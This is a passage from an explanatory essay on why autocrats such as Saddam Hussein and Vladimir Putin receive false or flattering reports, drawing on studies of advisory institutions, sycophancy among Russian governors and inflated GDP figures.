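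The false report about the air force also misled Saddam only for a time. About two months before the 2003 invasion, he decided to keep his aircraft out of the war because he thought they would be worse than useless against American ones. His men hid the planes in palm groves and buried some in sand.

### The war reports of 2003

The invasion began on 20 March 2003. American columns drove north towards Baghdad and mostly bypassed the southern cities. Party officials there reported truthfully that they still held the cities, but falsely claimed to have driven the Americans off with heavy losses. On 28 March one headquarters reported that a militia regiment near Diwaniyah had forced an enemy column to withdraw. The Americans had smashed the regiment and then turned in another direction, and it seems nobody was left to report the turn to Baghdad.

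An adviser to the regional command looked for the 30,000 militiamen the party had promised him and found fewer than one in ten. His hosts assured him that the rest were at home or changing shifts and would return soon.

On 30 March Saddam's secretary instructed the foreign minister to tell France and Russia that Iraq was winning and would accept only an unconditional American withdrawal. American tanks were then about 100 miles south of Baghdad, taking on fuel and ammunition for the final advance.

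Some of Saddam's information was misleading for other reasons. On the first day, the invaders destroyed or cut off at least 34 Iraqi observation posts, with especially rapid losses near the Jordanian border. On 24 March Russian intelligence told Baghdad that an American division was on its way to Jordan. Saddam wrongly but reasonably concluded from this evidence that the main attack would come from the west. The Americans were trying hard to confuse him, and even Hamdani, who was much better informed, mistook an American feint for a major attack.

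At an emergency meeting on 2 April, the defence minister relayed a message from Saddam that the advance from the south was a trick. Hamdani told Qusay that it was the main attack and would soon cross the Euphrates southwest of the capital. The army's chief of staff answered that they must all be "100 percent with Saddam". Hamdani then heard by phone that the Americans were attacking the bridge he had been describing. By his account, most of the others ignored the news and went back to discussing minefields on the wrong side of Baghdad.

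Hamdani had asked ten days earlier for permission to blow up that bridge, but Saddam refused. He generally wanted Iraq's bridges intact so his troops could move quickly against a revolt. Hamdani secretly ordered a colonel to destroy this one anyway if the enemy came near, but his chief of staff cancelled the order because he thought the security services would kill Hamdani for it.

### Advice that Saddam heard and rejected

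Several advisers did contradict Saddam. In September 1990 the army's chief of staff, Nizar al-Khazraji, gave him two reports predicting that Iraq would lose a war with the United States over Kuwait. Saddam ended the meeting before al-Khazraji had finished and later dismissed him. In October 1994, when Saddam announced a second invasion of Kuwait, some Republican Guard division commanders warned him that their troops could not yet fight the Americans. He considered jailing the most outspoken of them but instead told him not to read so much. The invasion did not happen, probably because large numbers of American troops arrived in Kuwait rather than because of the commanders' warnings.

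Hamdani kept his post after his 1995 speech and rose to command a corps. He had unusual protection because both of Saddam's sons and a son of Aziz had served in his battalion during the war with Iran.

In December 2002 the Republican Guard's chief of staff presented a new plan to defend Baghdad with rings of troops, who would all fall back together from one ring to the next. Hamdani objected again, pointing out that concentrating forces around cities would not protect them from American air power. Others complained that the plan ignored rivers and bridges. Qusay replied that Saddam had already signed it. Hamdani thought the plan stupid, but another general said that ring defences were standard doctrine at Iraq's staff college. Hamdani proposed fighting inside the cities instead, where American technology would be less useful. The Joint Center for Operational Analysis thinks this would have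 killed more of the invaders but would probably not have stopped them.

Most evidence of dissent comes from the people who say they dissented. Ramadan said that he and Aziz had expressed doubts about invading Kuwait in 1990, saying that Iraq was not ready. The vote was unanimous, and nobody else at the meeting remembered their objections, so if they did speak up, they must have done so mildly. On the tapes, ministers often repeat Saddam's opinions back to him. In a recording from about 1995, one of them says that after its experience in Somalia, America would rather bomb Iraq than send troops, which Saddam already believed.

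Saddam had held that view for years, and it did not depend on false reports. He knew the United States had left Vietnam after 58,000 of its troops died, whereas Iraq, by Hamdani's figure, had lost 51,000 in one battle against Iran. He had watched the Americans stop short of Baghdad in 1991 and leave Somalia after losing 19 men. He also expected France and Russia, which had valuable contracts in Iraq, to block a war at the United Nations.

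Saddam's military attachés and the internet both gave his intelligence service good information about the American build-up. He resembled Stalin in 1941, who had accurate reports of German divisions but explained them with a mistaken theory. His officers' lies mattered most in sustaining his final reason for confidence, the belief that Iraqi soldiers would inflict more casualties than the Americans could bear. Aziz blamed those lies for Saddam's misjudgement of Iraq's ability to deter an attack. An honest account of the army's condition would have weakened Saddam's confidence in his soldiers, but he could still have trusted in French and Russian vetoes and American timidity.

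Aziz and the other captured officials had an obvious interest in describing Saddam as a tyrant nobody could speak to. Situation reports and recordings made before the regime fell show that officers did send him false good news, but not how many did so out of fear and how many to win favour. Interviewers found that al-Majid had an excellent memory, except about his own decisions. When asked how Saddam treated people who brought bad news, he said, "I don't know," and the Iraq Survey Group concluded that he had never known anyone to do so.

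## Russia's planning for the invasion of Ukraine and its war reports since

Like Saddam, Vladimir Putin badly misjudged a foreign enemy, although he had been a professional intelligence officer. He invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, apparently expecting to win within days, but by December 2026 the war had lasted almost five years. Kirichenko (2026), in *Does Putin Have Any Clue About the Real Ukrainian Frontline?*, cites leaked Russian figures of 500,000 or more Russian soldiers killed.

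Putin had served in the KGB and became head of its main successor, the FSB, in 1998. In *The autocrat's intelligence paradox*, Dylan, Gioe and Grossfeld (2023) note that this background had seemed to give him an unusual advantage in judging secret information, and ask why it did not. The evidence about Putin's secret briefings is weaker than the evidence about Saddam, whose files the Americans captured. Without the Kremlin's files, outsiders rely on foreign intelligence officials, Ukrainian prosecutors and journalists' sources.

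### The Fifth Service's reports

The FSB is Russia's domestic security service, but it also spies on the former Soviet republics. General Sergei Beseda headed its Fifth Service, which both collected intelligence in Ukraine and wrote strategic analysis for the president. The Fifth Service reportedly assured Putin that Ukrainians would welcome the removal of their leaders and that Russia would win in a few days with few Russian deaths, according to *The Ukraine war and the shift in Russian intelligence priorities* (Riehle, 2024).

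In February 2022, a few weeks before the invasion, the FSB sponsored an opinion poll in Ukraine. Only 27% of respondents trusted the president's office, 28% the police and 23% the domestic security services. Forty per cent, most of them in the east and south, were unwilling to serve in the army or otherwise resist an invader. But 68% trusted the army, and 51% were confident it could repel an invasion. Riehle thinks the poll probably encouraged the FSB to believe that Ukrainians would accept a Russian takeover.

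The figures do not support that belief. People who distrust their president may still fight a foreign army, and most respondents did not expect an invasion, so they were guessing how they would react to one. Ukraine also did not need a majority to fight. Just 5% of its roughly 30 million adults would outnumber an invasion force of 150,000 by ten to one. The FSB seems to have drawn the wrong conclusion from reasonably good data.

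Russia's agents in Ukraine were another source of optimism. By January 2023 Ukraine's security service claimed to have exposed more than 600 Russian agents since the invasion began. Riehle warns that such announcements often contain propaganda, but some cases went to trial. A court convicted Vasiliy Mekheda, who worked in the secretariat of Ukraine's cabinet and had access to a wide range of secrets. Ukrainian authorities suspected that his handler worked for the Fifth Service.

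Antikor, a Ukrainian group of investigative journalists, concluded that Russian services had also recruited people to fill posts in a new, Russian-backed government. These recruits were poor judges of whether that government would be popular, because they were unusually friendly to Russia and had good reason to say that the public would accept them. The officers who recruited them also had little reason to tell Moscow that the network was useless.

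The same network could be accurate about other things. Ukraine's interior minister at the time, Denys Monastyrskyi, said Russian forces appeared to know where Ukrainian units were before the invasion. Agents can observe military positions without knowing whether the troops there will fight.

### The meeting of 21 February

Very few people knew the plan. Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner (2024) note in *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021* that the invasion surprised even members of Russia's government and armed forces. The secrecy excluded people who might have found faults in the plan. For example, an officer who thinks he is on an exercise has no reason to warn that he lacks the fuel for a war.

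On 21 February 2022, three days before the invasion, Russian television showed Putin asking his Security Council whether Russia should recognise two separatist territories in eastern Ukraine as independent states. He sat alone behind a desk, far from the council members, and called them one at a time to a lectern. Sergei Naryshkin, the head of foreign intelligence, suggested giving the West one last chance to negotiate, then began to stammer. Putin told him to speak plainly. Naryshkin said he supported making the territories part of Russia, and Putin replied that this was not what they were discussing. Everyone who spoke supported recognition, and Putin signed the decrees that evening.

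The broadcast is weak evidence of how these men talked in private, because the Kremlin had recorded and edited it for the public. It does show that Putin was willing to humiliate his spy chief on national television over a clumsy answer. Nobody discussed an invasion on camera, although the troops were already in place.

Accurate forecasts appeared in the Russian press before the invasion. On 3 February, Mikhail Khodaryonok, a retired colonel who had served in the General Staff's operations directorate, published an article in a military weekly ridiculing commentators who thought Ukrainians would not defend their government. He predicted that a massive missile strike would not destroy Ukraine's army, that the West would send weapons, and that Russia would not win quickly. A few days earlier, Leonid Ivashov, a retired general who led an officers' association, had published an appeal against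 the war and called on Putin to resign. He warned that the war would make Russians and Ukrainians lasting enemies and isolate Russia.

Neither man needed secret information to reach these conclusions or depended on Putin for promotion. It is not known whether Putin read their conclusions. In May 2022, Khodaryonok said on state television that the whole world was against Russia and that the situation would get worse, but he softened his remarks two days later.

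### Explanations for the mistake

The most common explanation is that the FSB told Putin what he wanted to hear. Riehle describes the FSB's analysis as pandering to leaders who were bent on punishing Ukraine regardless of the consequences. If this is right, some officers presumably knew that what they wrote was wrong, but there is little public evidence of that. One FSB officer boasted to a contact that he had already picked out his apartment in Kyiv. He either believed the forecast or was keeping up the pretence when he didn't need to.

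The Russian journalist Andrei Soldatov, who has long covered the security services, argues that Putin wanted action from the FSB rather than data. In his view, the main job of the FSB's Fifth Service was to prepare a change of government in Kyiv, so it was reporting on a country where it was also running an operation. *No War for Old Spies*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, gives this some support. Putin and his security chiefs joined the KGB in the 1970s and rebuilt something like it after 2000. Russians call such agencies "special services". Their first task is to act against the regime's enemies, and foreign intelligence is largely a by-product.

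Soldatov's explanation also accounts for the poll. People planning an occupation would want to know where resistance would be weakest, and the FSB learned that it was in the east and south. The FSB was then judging whether its own preparations would succeed, as the RBMK's designers judged the safety of their own reactor.

Dylan and colleagues hold Putin himself responsible. They describe him as the arbiter of a system with little capacity for dispassionate assessment. In their account, he had largely made up his mind and acted as his own analyst, so better FSB reports might have changed little.

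The timing gives this last explanation some support. Gustafson and colleagues report that American intelligence judged a major attack likely as early as October 2021. Officials also believed then that the Russians expected to take Kyiv in 72 hours. The FSB's poll came about four months later, so it cannot have been the source of that expectation, though earlier FSB reports may have been. American officials still thought in January that Putin had not made a final decision, so the Fifth Service could have removed his last doubts even if it did not give him the idea.

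Beseda's later treatment is harder to interpret. Ostbo's *Russia is not a KGB state* calls the intelligence faulty or even fabricated, yet finds that those responsible suffered very little. Beseda was reputedly under arrest for a while, but he kept his post for two more years and then became an adviser to the FSB's director. This was remarkably lenient if Putin thought the general had deceived him into a disastrous war. It fits better with a ruler who got the answer he had asked for, as Stalin did from Golikov in 1941. But The Cipher Brief's *Russia's Intelligence Services After the War* offers another explanation, that Putin can't disgrace the services without harming himself, because they guard his hold on power and he has tied his reputation to theirs.

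Fear of Putin cannot explain why so many people outside Russia also misjudged the war. According to *Armies and Autocrats*, an article in the Journal of Democracy, most experts predicted that the Russian army would defeat Ukraine quickly. American and British intelligence agencies foresaw the invasion, but Gustafson and colleagues find gaps in the agencies' assessments of Russia's capability and Ukraine's ability to resist.

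French military intelligence correctly judged that an invasion would have a "monstrous cost", but wrongly concluded that Putin would probably choose another option. Many independent analysts also considered a full-scale invasion unlikely, according to War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs. They assumed that Putin saw the same costs they did.

An honest Russian analyst could therefore have overrated the Russian army too. The Fifth Service's more distinctive error was to think that Ukrainians would welcome the invaders, even though it had a poll on the subject, hundreds of agents, and a common language with many Ukrainians. Putin's own convictions probably led him to attack, while the FSB's optimism seems to have encouraged him to plan for a few days of fighting and a grateful population.

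### "Pretty reports" from the front

The invasion force failed to take Kyiv and withdrew from northern Ukraine within six weeks. Complaints about dishonest reporting soon followed, many from Russia's military bloggers, who support the war and have sources in the army. The Institute for the Study of War's *Hiding Russia's Weakness* describes bloggers in late 2022 accusing the defence ministry of performing for the camera instead of fixing the army's problems. Some renamed the ministry the "Ministry of Camouflage Selfies". The institute, a Washington think tank that tracks the front daily, has become the main outside source on these claims.

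In December 2025 a general told Putin at a public briefing that the Ukrainian city of Kupiansk was under Russian control, and Putin gave him the Gold Star, Russia's highest military honour. Three days later Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelenskyy posted a video of himself at the entrance to the city, according to Euromaidan Press' *Putin clings to phantom victories as generals feed him battlefield fiction*.

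Putin made similar claims himself the following year. At a press conference in Bishkek on 1 September 2026, he said that his forces had encircled Ukrainian units in two places in the Kharkiv region and captured the small city of Sviatohirsk. He cited the General Staff and "other agencies", and called his information "fairly objective". Meduza's *Putin announced battlefield encirclements that the evidence doesn’t show* (2026) found that the army's documented gains did not match his account, but that the Russian offensive was speeding up elsewhere. Kirichenko writes that days later Ukraine released footage from inside Sviatohirsk, well behind the front line.

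Later that month Ukrainian troops advanced near Lyman, in the Donetsk region. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian milbloggers blame false reports as Ukraine advances near Lyman* (2026) describes a debate among Russian war correspondents about how much false reporting had contributed to the defeat. A commander who has falsely reported capturing a village can hardly request artillery fire on it, and his superiors may leave the sector thinly defended because they think the enemy is miles away.

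The New Voice of Ukraine's *Kremlin uses fabricated battlefield reports to push maximalist demands in Ukraine talks* (2026) summarises an assessment of the "culture of lying" in Russian battlefield reporting, which the Institute for the Study of War published on 15 November 2026. A prominent Russian blogger had written the day before that units were reporting small raids as the capture of whole settlements. Russians call such dispatches *krasivye doklady* ("pretty reports"). The blogger said that the high command encouraged them by promoting officers who reported success, and that officials had announced the capture of some places several times while leaving out Ukrainian counter-attacks.

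The blogger also said the reports become more exaggerated at each level of command. Rob Lee, an American military analyst whom Kirichenko interviewed, said Russian commanders have maps showing their troops 10 to 15 kilometres ahead of their real positions. Five levels of command could produce an error of that size if each moved the line forward by two or three kilometres.

Lee thinks the lying starts with Putin's unrealistic objectives. Commanders who receive impossible deadlines lie to keep their posts, then lose soldiers trying to make their false reports true. Some send men forward to hold up a flag for a photograph, and Ukrainian forces have inflicted heavy losses on units that do this.

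The demand for photographs shows that someone higher up wanted proof, but AI has made such proof easier to fake. BBC News Ukraine reported in September 2026 that Russian units were using AI to put their soldiers into footage of villages they had not entered. In early December Lee said that the army had recently dismissed a regiment commander for presenting such videos as evidence of an advance. According to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian regiment commander reportedly fired for using AI to fake battlefield gains* (2026), the Institute for the Study of War could not tell whether the dismissal was the start of a reform or an isolated case.

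### Documented and disputed claims

Putin's public statements, the Kupiansk briefing and the Ukrainian footage are all on record and together prove that he has repeated false claims about the front. The Russian bloggers' complaints are strong evidence that inflated reporting is common. The bloggers want Russia to win, so they have little reason to invent failures, although some have long-running feuds with the defence ministry.

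Evidence about what Putin hears in private is much weaker. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Former top officials say Putin being misled about progress of war* (2026) summarises a June 2026 *Financial Times* report in which two former senior Kremlin officials said Putin was increasingly deluded about both the army's progress and Russia's technological advances. Both men are anonymous and no longer in office, and it is unclear how much of Putin's briefing they could see. Zelenskyy said in November that Putin lived in "a completely different information space", but he was negotiating against Putin at the time and wanted American officials to disbelieve the Russian maps.

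In October Valery Gerasimov, the chief of Russia's General Staff, said that his troops had taken more than 1,800 square kilometres since September. Ukraine's General Staff claimed in response that its forces had liberated more land than they had lost. *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn* (Jomini of the West, 2026), an independent measurement, found that Russia lost more ground than it gained in each of the six reporting periods up to 30 November. Most of that time came after Gerasimov spoke, so the finding does not settle the dispute about September. The Russian army was doing badly by its own standards, but it was not collapsing. In the last of those weeks it advanced in several places, while Ukraine gained nothing.

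### Whether Putin believes the reports

At talks in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November 2026, Russian negotiators claimed to have captured half of the territory that Ukraine still held in the Donbas, the eastern region Putin most wants. Whether or not they believed it, the claim was useful because it supported the argument that Ukraine was about to lose the land anyway and might as well give it up in a settlement.

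The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, has argued since at least 2025 that Putin uses exaggerated claims to pressure the West. Its *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 29, 2025* judged that talk of an imminent Ukrainian collapse was probably an attempt to win concessions Russia could not secure by force. The Atlantic Council, another American think tank, also sees Western leaders as the main audience for these claims. It notes that Putin reportedly told two of President Donald Trump's envoys that Russia was making "real progress".

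The evidence for Putin's motive in these arguments is that his claims are useful to him, but a ruler can believe a claim and also find it useful. In its November 2026 assessment, the institute wrote both that the top commanders probably have a badly distorted view of the front and that Putin and Gerasimov use the inflated reports as a weapon in negotiations.

Some evidence suggests that Putin knows more than he admits. In June 2026 he began to acknowledge some setbacks in public, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Putin admits some Russian frontline failures* (2026). The Institute for the Study of War thought he was trying to appear better informed. Even so, he must have heard of some failures to choose which ones to admit. Tymochko, a Ukrainian serviceman, told the news outlet Espreso that Putin "knows the real information", but did not explain how he himself could know this.

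Putin also has more than one source of information. American documents leaked in April 2023 indicated that the FSB had accused the defence ministry of undercounting Russian casualties. The FSB's own estimate was reportedly about twice the figure Defence Minister Sergei Shoigu had given in December. Modern Diplomacy's *The Failures of Russian Intelligence in the Ukraine War* (2023) accepts this as a sign that Russian agencies will sometimes deliver bad news, but points out that the FSB stood to gain by discrediting a rival. Putin could have dismissed the higher number for that reason.

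Ukraine quickly disproved the claims about Kupiansk and Sviatohirsk, which is some evidence that Putin sincerely believed them. If he had been lying carefully, he would have picked places where Zelenskyy could not film himself three days later. But Putin might not care about being caught if the claim impresses the White House or Russian viewers first. He may also dismiss Ukrainian videos as propaganda, as Stalin dismissed British warnings.

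Military decisions would be better evidence than speeches. Lee says that commanders send more troops to take ground they have already claimed, which suggests that their superiors believed the claims and based plans on them. This is weaker evidence of what Putin believes, because he does not choose the objectives of individual regiments. Lee cautiously concludes that Putin "likely believes the situation on the frontline is better than it really is". That seems the best reading of the evidence. He probably knows that the advance is slow and brings heavy losses, but still overestimates how soon it will succeed.

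Even a partial mistake of this kind could prolong the war. If Putin expects to capture the rest of the Donbas in six months, he will weigh a compromise against six months of losses. If it would really take three years, refusing to compromise would mean roughly six times the losses. Analysts quoted by The Moscow Times (2025) similarly argued in September 2025 that his belief in victory removed any incentive for serious peace talks.

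Few officials have reason to correct Putin. The Atlantic Council reports that Andrei Klepach, a leading economist at Russia's national development bank, lost his post after a speech he gave became public. In it, he dismissed hopes of a Ukrainian collapse and warned that Russia was "almost certainly" heading for a social crisis.

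## Are personalist rulers worse informed than other leaders?

Klepach lost his post after a pessimistic speech, but officials in democracies have also lost theirs after reporting unwelcome findings. To find out whether personalist rulers are usually worse informed than other leaders, researchers have to compare many countries, including ones whose leaders avoided trouble. Nobody can observe what hundreds of leaders believed, so they study failures in international crises, flattering speeches and inflated growth figures instead.

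### Foreign policy advice in 152 countries

*Bureaucracies at War* (Jost 2024) compares how 152 countries organised advice on foreign policy and defence between 1946 and 2015. It examines whether diplomats, officers and spies can get information to the leader, for example by sitting on the council where he makes decisions, and whether their agencies can see and challenge one another's reports.

In what Jost calls integrated institutions, agencies report to the leader and can check one another. India moved towards this design when it set up a National Security Council in the late 1990s. In siloed institutions, agencies report to the leader but cannot check one another. Pakistan's prime ministers in the 1990s heard from diplomats, military officers and spies in a cabinet committee, but those officials had few ways to compare information beforehand. Fragmented institutions keep officials away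 from the leader's decisions altogether. Khrushchev's Soviet Union came close to this, since for much of his rule neither the foreign ministry nor the KGB had a seat on the top party body or the Defence Council. Jost also defines a rare "dictatorial" type.

A leader with siloed institutions receives plenty of information, but nobody corrects the errors in it. When institutions are fragmented, the leader is unaware of things his own government knows, and officials who cannot influence decisions have little reason to gather more information.

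Jost counts a crisis as a miscalculation if the state that started it failed to achieve its main aims. Since the Second World War, states have failed in more than half of the crises they started. States with integrated institutions were significantly less likely to miscalculate than states with siloed or fragmented ones. Mastro (2025), who reviews the book in *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, considers the analysis's biggest contribution to be its finding that institutional design predicts crisis decisions better than regime type does.

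Failure in a crisis is only indirect evidence that a leader was misinformed. A leader who knowingly takes a one-in-three chance will usually fail, and a misinformed leader may get lucky. Jost therefore also examines individual decisions in China, India, Pakistan and the United States to see whether officials had information that might have prevented a mistake.

In one account, Mao was a personalist dictator who was well advised in one crisis and badly advised in another. In 1962, during a confrontation with the United States over Taiwan, he still consulted widely and avoided serious errors. By 1969 he doubted the bureaucracy's loyalty and had shut it out of his decisions. That year Chinese troops ambushed Soviet forces on the border because Mao expected the attack to make Moscow ease tensions. Some of his diplomats privately questioned how serious the Soviet threat was.

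Mao's personal power had also grown by 1969, because the Cultural Revolution had removed many senior colleagues who were still running much of the government in 1962. The comparison therefore cannot fully separate the effect of institutions from that of personalism, and it covers only foreign policy. The confrontation over Taiwan came three years after Mao dismissed Peng Dehuai for criticising the Great Leap, so a ruler can apparently listen to advice on one subject and punish it on another.

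Non-personalist leaders made similar mistakes. Jost links the misjudgements of Mao's successors in their 1979 war with Vietnam to fragmented advice. He blames siloed advice for their handling of a crisis in 2001, after a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane. In India, a democracy, Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru set up outposts on land that China also claimed, thinking China was unlikely to retaliate. His defence advisers feared India could not hold them, and India lost the war that followed in 1962.

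US President Lyndon Johnson moved discussion of Vietnam from the National Security Council to informal Tuesday lunches. Before he escalated the war in 1965, several official war games had forecast that doing so would not stop North Vietnam from supporting the insurgency in the South.

### Why leaders accept worse advice

Leaders can change these arrangements fairly easily, and nearly two in five leaders since 1946 have switched from one type to another. Most switched years after taking office, which suggests that personal preference was not the only reason. Jost argues that they were responding to changes in how much they feared their own officials.

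Officials who sit on the leader's council, see all the reports and know one another are useful to him, but they are also better able to oppose him in public or overthrow him. An example with invented figures shows why he might do without them. Suppose a leader expects to start one foreign crisis, and failure would give him a 10% chance of losing office. Such a council would cut his chance of failure from 60% to 40%, which reduces his risk of losing office by two percentage points. If it also makes officials three points more likely to remove him, he is safer without it, but his country then faces a 60% chance of a failed crisis instead of 40%.

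This resembles the loyalty-competence trade-off, except that the leader weakens the connections between officials instead of choosing less able ones. In Jost's account, leaders who fear their bureaucracy tend to choose fragmented institutions if their survival depends on domestic issues. If they face serious foreign threats, they accept the somewhat greater political risk of siloed institutions.

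The argument also helps explain why dictators with weak armies start wars. Coup-proofing means arranging the armed forces and security services so that they cannot overthrow the ruler, which often makes them less competent. Jost adds that coup-proofing makes the ruler less able to see how weak his forces have become.

Personalist rulers are not necessarily badly advised. In Jost's theory, a strongman who feels secure can risk integrated institutions, while an elected leader who fears his generals may avoid them. Pakistan's elected governments kept siloed institutions partly because of the threat of a coup. In 1999 Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif approved an incursion at Kargil, in Indian-held Kashmir, without a good way to test the army's advice. Pakistani diplomats already knew that other countries were unlikely to tolerate the incursion.

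A frightened leader might also start a reckless crisis to win support at home, whatever his advisers told him. Fear could then cause both the poor institutions and the failed crisis, and the link between the two would make better institutions look more helpful than they are.

### When officials are wrong too

Mastro finds Jost's book convincing overall but thinks it gives officials too much credit. Officials work with incomplete information and may disagree about what it means, even within one agency. Jost's case studies can make the right answer look clearer than it was at the time. A leader may also receive accurate intelligence and reject it because it conflicts with what he already believes, as Stalin did in 1941. Mastro adds that leaders tend to trust vivid personal impressions, such as those from meeting a foreign counterpart, while intelligence agencies pay more attention to weapons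 and troops, so the two can reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

American intelligence on Iraq before the 2003 invasion supports the objection that officials can be wrong themselves. In October 2002 the agencies issued a joint estimate that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme, had biological weapons and mobile laboratories to make them, and probably had up to 500 tons of chemical weapons. All of this was wrong. President George W. Bush appointed a commission, usually called the WMD Commission, to find out why. Its 2005 report includes a chapter on Iraq, *Case Study*.

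The agencies had collected very little evidence and had not tested it properly. Nearly all their information about mobile biological laboratories came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. CIA analysts trusted him too much because his stories matched what they already believed. Some intelligence officials had serious doubts about him before the war, but nobody told Secretary of State Colin Powell about them when he was trying to remove weak claims from a speech to the United Nations.

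Analysts also misread Iraq's attempts to buy strong aluminium tubes, which most agencies thought were for enriching uranium. The tubes had exactly the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. They knew Iraq had hidden a large nuclear programme before 1991, so they treated contrary evidence as a sign of further concealment.

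President Bush's daily intelligence briefing made the evidence seem stronger by repeating claims from the same source. Suppose Bush thought there was an even chance that the laboratories existed, and a report of them was twice as likely if they existed as if they didn't. Three independent reports would raise the chance to 89%, but three articles drawing on the same informant should raise it only to 67%.

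The commission found no evidence that political pressure had distorted the estimates, and every analyst it asked denied changing a judgement because of it. Analysts had reason to deny this, since it would have been misconduct, but the commission also had full access to the agencies' documents. It had no authority to examine how policymakers used the intelligence, so its finding does not rule out that they exaggerated it.

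If the commission is right, a democracy's intelligence agencies made a disastrous mistake even though they had none of the fear that led Iraqi officials to deceive Saddam. Like Stalin in 1941, they explained away evidence that contradicted their theory.

### Flattery and careers in Russia

Crisis outcomes are weak evidence of how officials behave towards a ruler from day to day. *Playing the Sycophant Card* (Baturo, Khokhlov and Tolstrup, 2025) studies sycophancy in almost 1,000 annual speeches by Russian governors to their regional parliaments, using text analysis to detect excessive praise of Putin and imitation of his rhetoric.

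Baturo explains in *Putin's 'yes men'* that governors in a weak position, such as those who were due for reappointment or came from poorer regions, flattered Putin most. Governors with other career options flattered him less. Sycophantic governors also stayed in office longer and were more likely to be promoted. Officials differed a good deal in how much they praised the ruler, even during Stalin's terror.

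Baturo and Khokhlov (2025), in *Personalization and Elite Rhetoric*, extended the collection to 1,055 speeches from 2007 to 2023 and counted references to Putin. Governors mentioned him more often after the arrest of senior officials in their own regions, which suggests that fear affected what they said. But they also mentioned him more when he was popular, so some of the praise probably reflected confidence that he would remain in power.

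Flattery also grew under a Soviet collective leadership. Speakers at the 1966 party congress mentioned Leonid Brezhnev an average of 1.7 times each, and by 1976 the average was 3.7. This was mild compared with the 1939 congress, just after Stalin's terror, where one speaker mentioned Stalin 117 times.

We cannot tell from the speeches what Putin believes. How often a governor praises him on television also may not indicate whether that governor sends the Kremlin honest information, such as accurate budgets. Baturo acknowledges that the research can neither confirm nor rule out that yes-men misled Putin about Ukraine. But if flattery helps governors keep their jobs, more and more of the people around the ruler will be willing to flatter him.

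American politicians seem to flatter for different reasons. In *Thank You, President*, Zeng, Zhang and Zeng studied more than 90,000 social media posts about Donald Trump by 276 Republican members of Congress. Senior members with safe seats were often more likely to flatter him, and evangelical Christians praised him more than others did. They conclude that praise mainly expressed a shared identity. A member who sincerely admires the president is not hiding bad news from him, but may be unlikely to notice it.

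An adviser may support a bad plan even if his leader is fair, as Axelrod and Page show in a model of "rational sycophancy". Suppose a war has a 90% chance of a small gain, worth 1, and a 10% chance of a disastrous loss of 20. On average it loses 1.1. If the leader rewards good advice and punishes bad advice equally, the adviser still does best to support the war, because he will probably be proved right. The leader also learns very little from one success about the danger he ran. This could happen in any kind of government.

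### Growth figures and lights at night

Governments of all kinds would like to report faster growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what an economy produces. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, Martinez (2022) checks their figures against the light that satellites record at night, which usually increases as an economy grows and is hard to fake.

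Using data from 184 countries between 1992 and 2013, Martinez estimates that autocracies overstated annual GDP growth by about 35%. In the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the study, for example, a true growth rate of 2% becomes 2.7%. The estimate is based on comparing reported GDP with nighttime light. If a 10% increase in light usually goes with 3% growth in reported GDP in democracies but about 4% in dictatorships, the dictatorships may be exaggerating.

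Martinez found a larger gap in the relation between light and GDP where governments had more reason to exaggerate or faced weaker constraints. In an earlier draft, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2017), the gap grew in the year before elections and in years of low growth. It appeared in government spending and investment, where the state supplies the numbers, but not in exports and imports, which trading partners also record. A different mix of industries could also change the relation between light and GDP, but it would not easily explain this pattern.

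This is good evidence that autocracies publish inflated figures, but it does not show that their rulers believe them. A dictator may know the real figure and order his statisticians to publish a better one. Li Keqiang, later China's premier, reportedly admitted that the country's GDP figures were unreliable. In other cases, lower officials supply the false figures. The draft cites evidence that Chinese provincial officials exaggerated growth in their reports to Beijing, but suggests that this system may be unusual.

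Martinez also compares autocracies with democracies, not personalist rulers with other autocrats. The draft found a larger gap in civilian dictatorships than in military or royal ones, but a civilian dictatorship can be either personalist or run by a party. Democratic governments sometimes overstate growth too. *Political entrenchment and GDP misreporting* (2019) found that support for them rose afterward, with an overstatement of about 1% associated with a gain of half a percent in the share of people who intended to vote for the government.

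### Two American dismissals in 2025

Stalin had the officials in charge of the 1937 Soviet census executed after it produced unsatisfactory results. The head of an American statistical agency risks much less but can still lose the job. On 1 August 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July, and it cut its earlier estimates for May and June by a total of 258,000. Within hours, President Trump ordered the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, to be fired. He said, without giving evidence, that the bureau had rigged the figures to make him and his party look bad. His economic adviser Kevin Hassett said Trump wanted his own people there to make the figures more reliable.

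The bureau routinely revises its estimates as late replies from employers arrive, and the commissioner does not compile those estimates. Trump's first choice to replace McEntarfer was E. J. Antoni, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation, but the White House withdrew the nomination at the end of September. While the nomination was pending, the bureau announced that the country probably had 911,000 fewer jobs in March 2025 than it had reported. The dismissal evidently did not stop the bureau from publishing bad news. But this revision was easier for Trump to accept because most of the months it covered fell under his predecessor, and the White House called it proof that the bureau was broken.

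On 22 August Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency. In a preliminary report leaked in June, the agency had said that American air strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme by only a few months, while Trump insisted that they had obliterated it. Officials attributed Kruse's removal to a loss of confidence and did not mention the report. Hegseth also dismissed two senior naval officers that day, so the connection with the report is plausible but unproven. The report may also have underestimated the damage, since the director of the CIA said soon afterwards that newer intelligence showed it would take years to repair.

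In a review published the same month, Mastro thinks Trump's treatment of the bureaucracy fits Jost's theory, because Trump concentrates on domestic issues and seems to be creating fragmented institutions. McEntarfer and Kruse did not go to prison, and journalists and members of Congress could openly question both dismissals. But officials who want to keep their jobs may still become more careful about what they report.

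### Personal rule, institutions and secrecy

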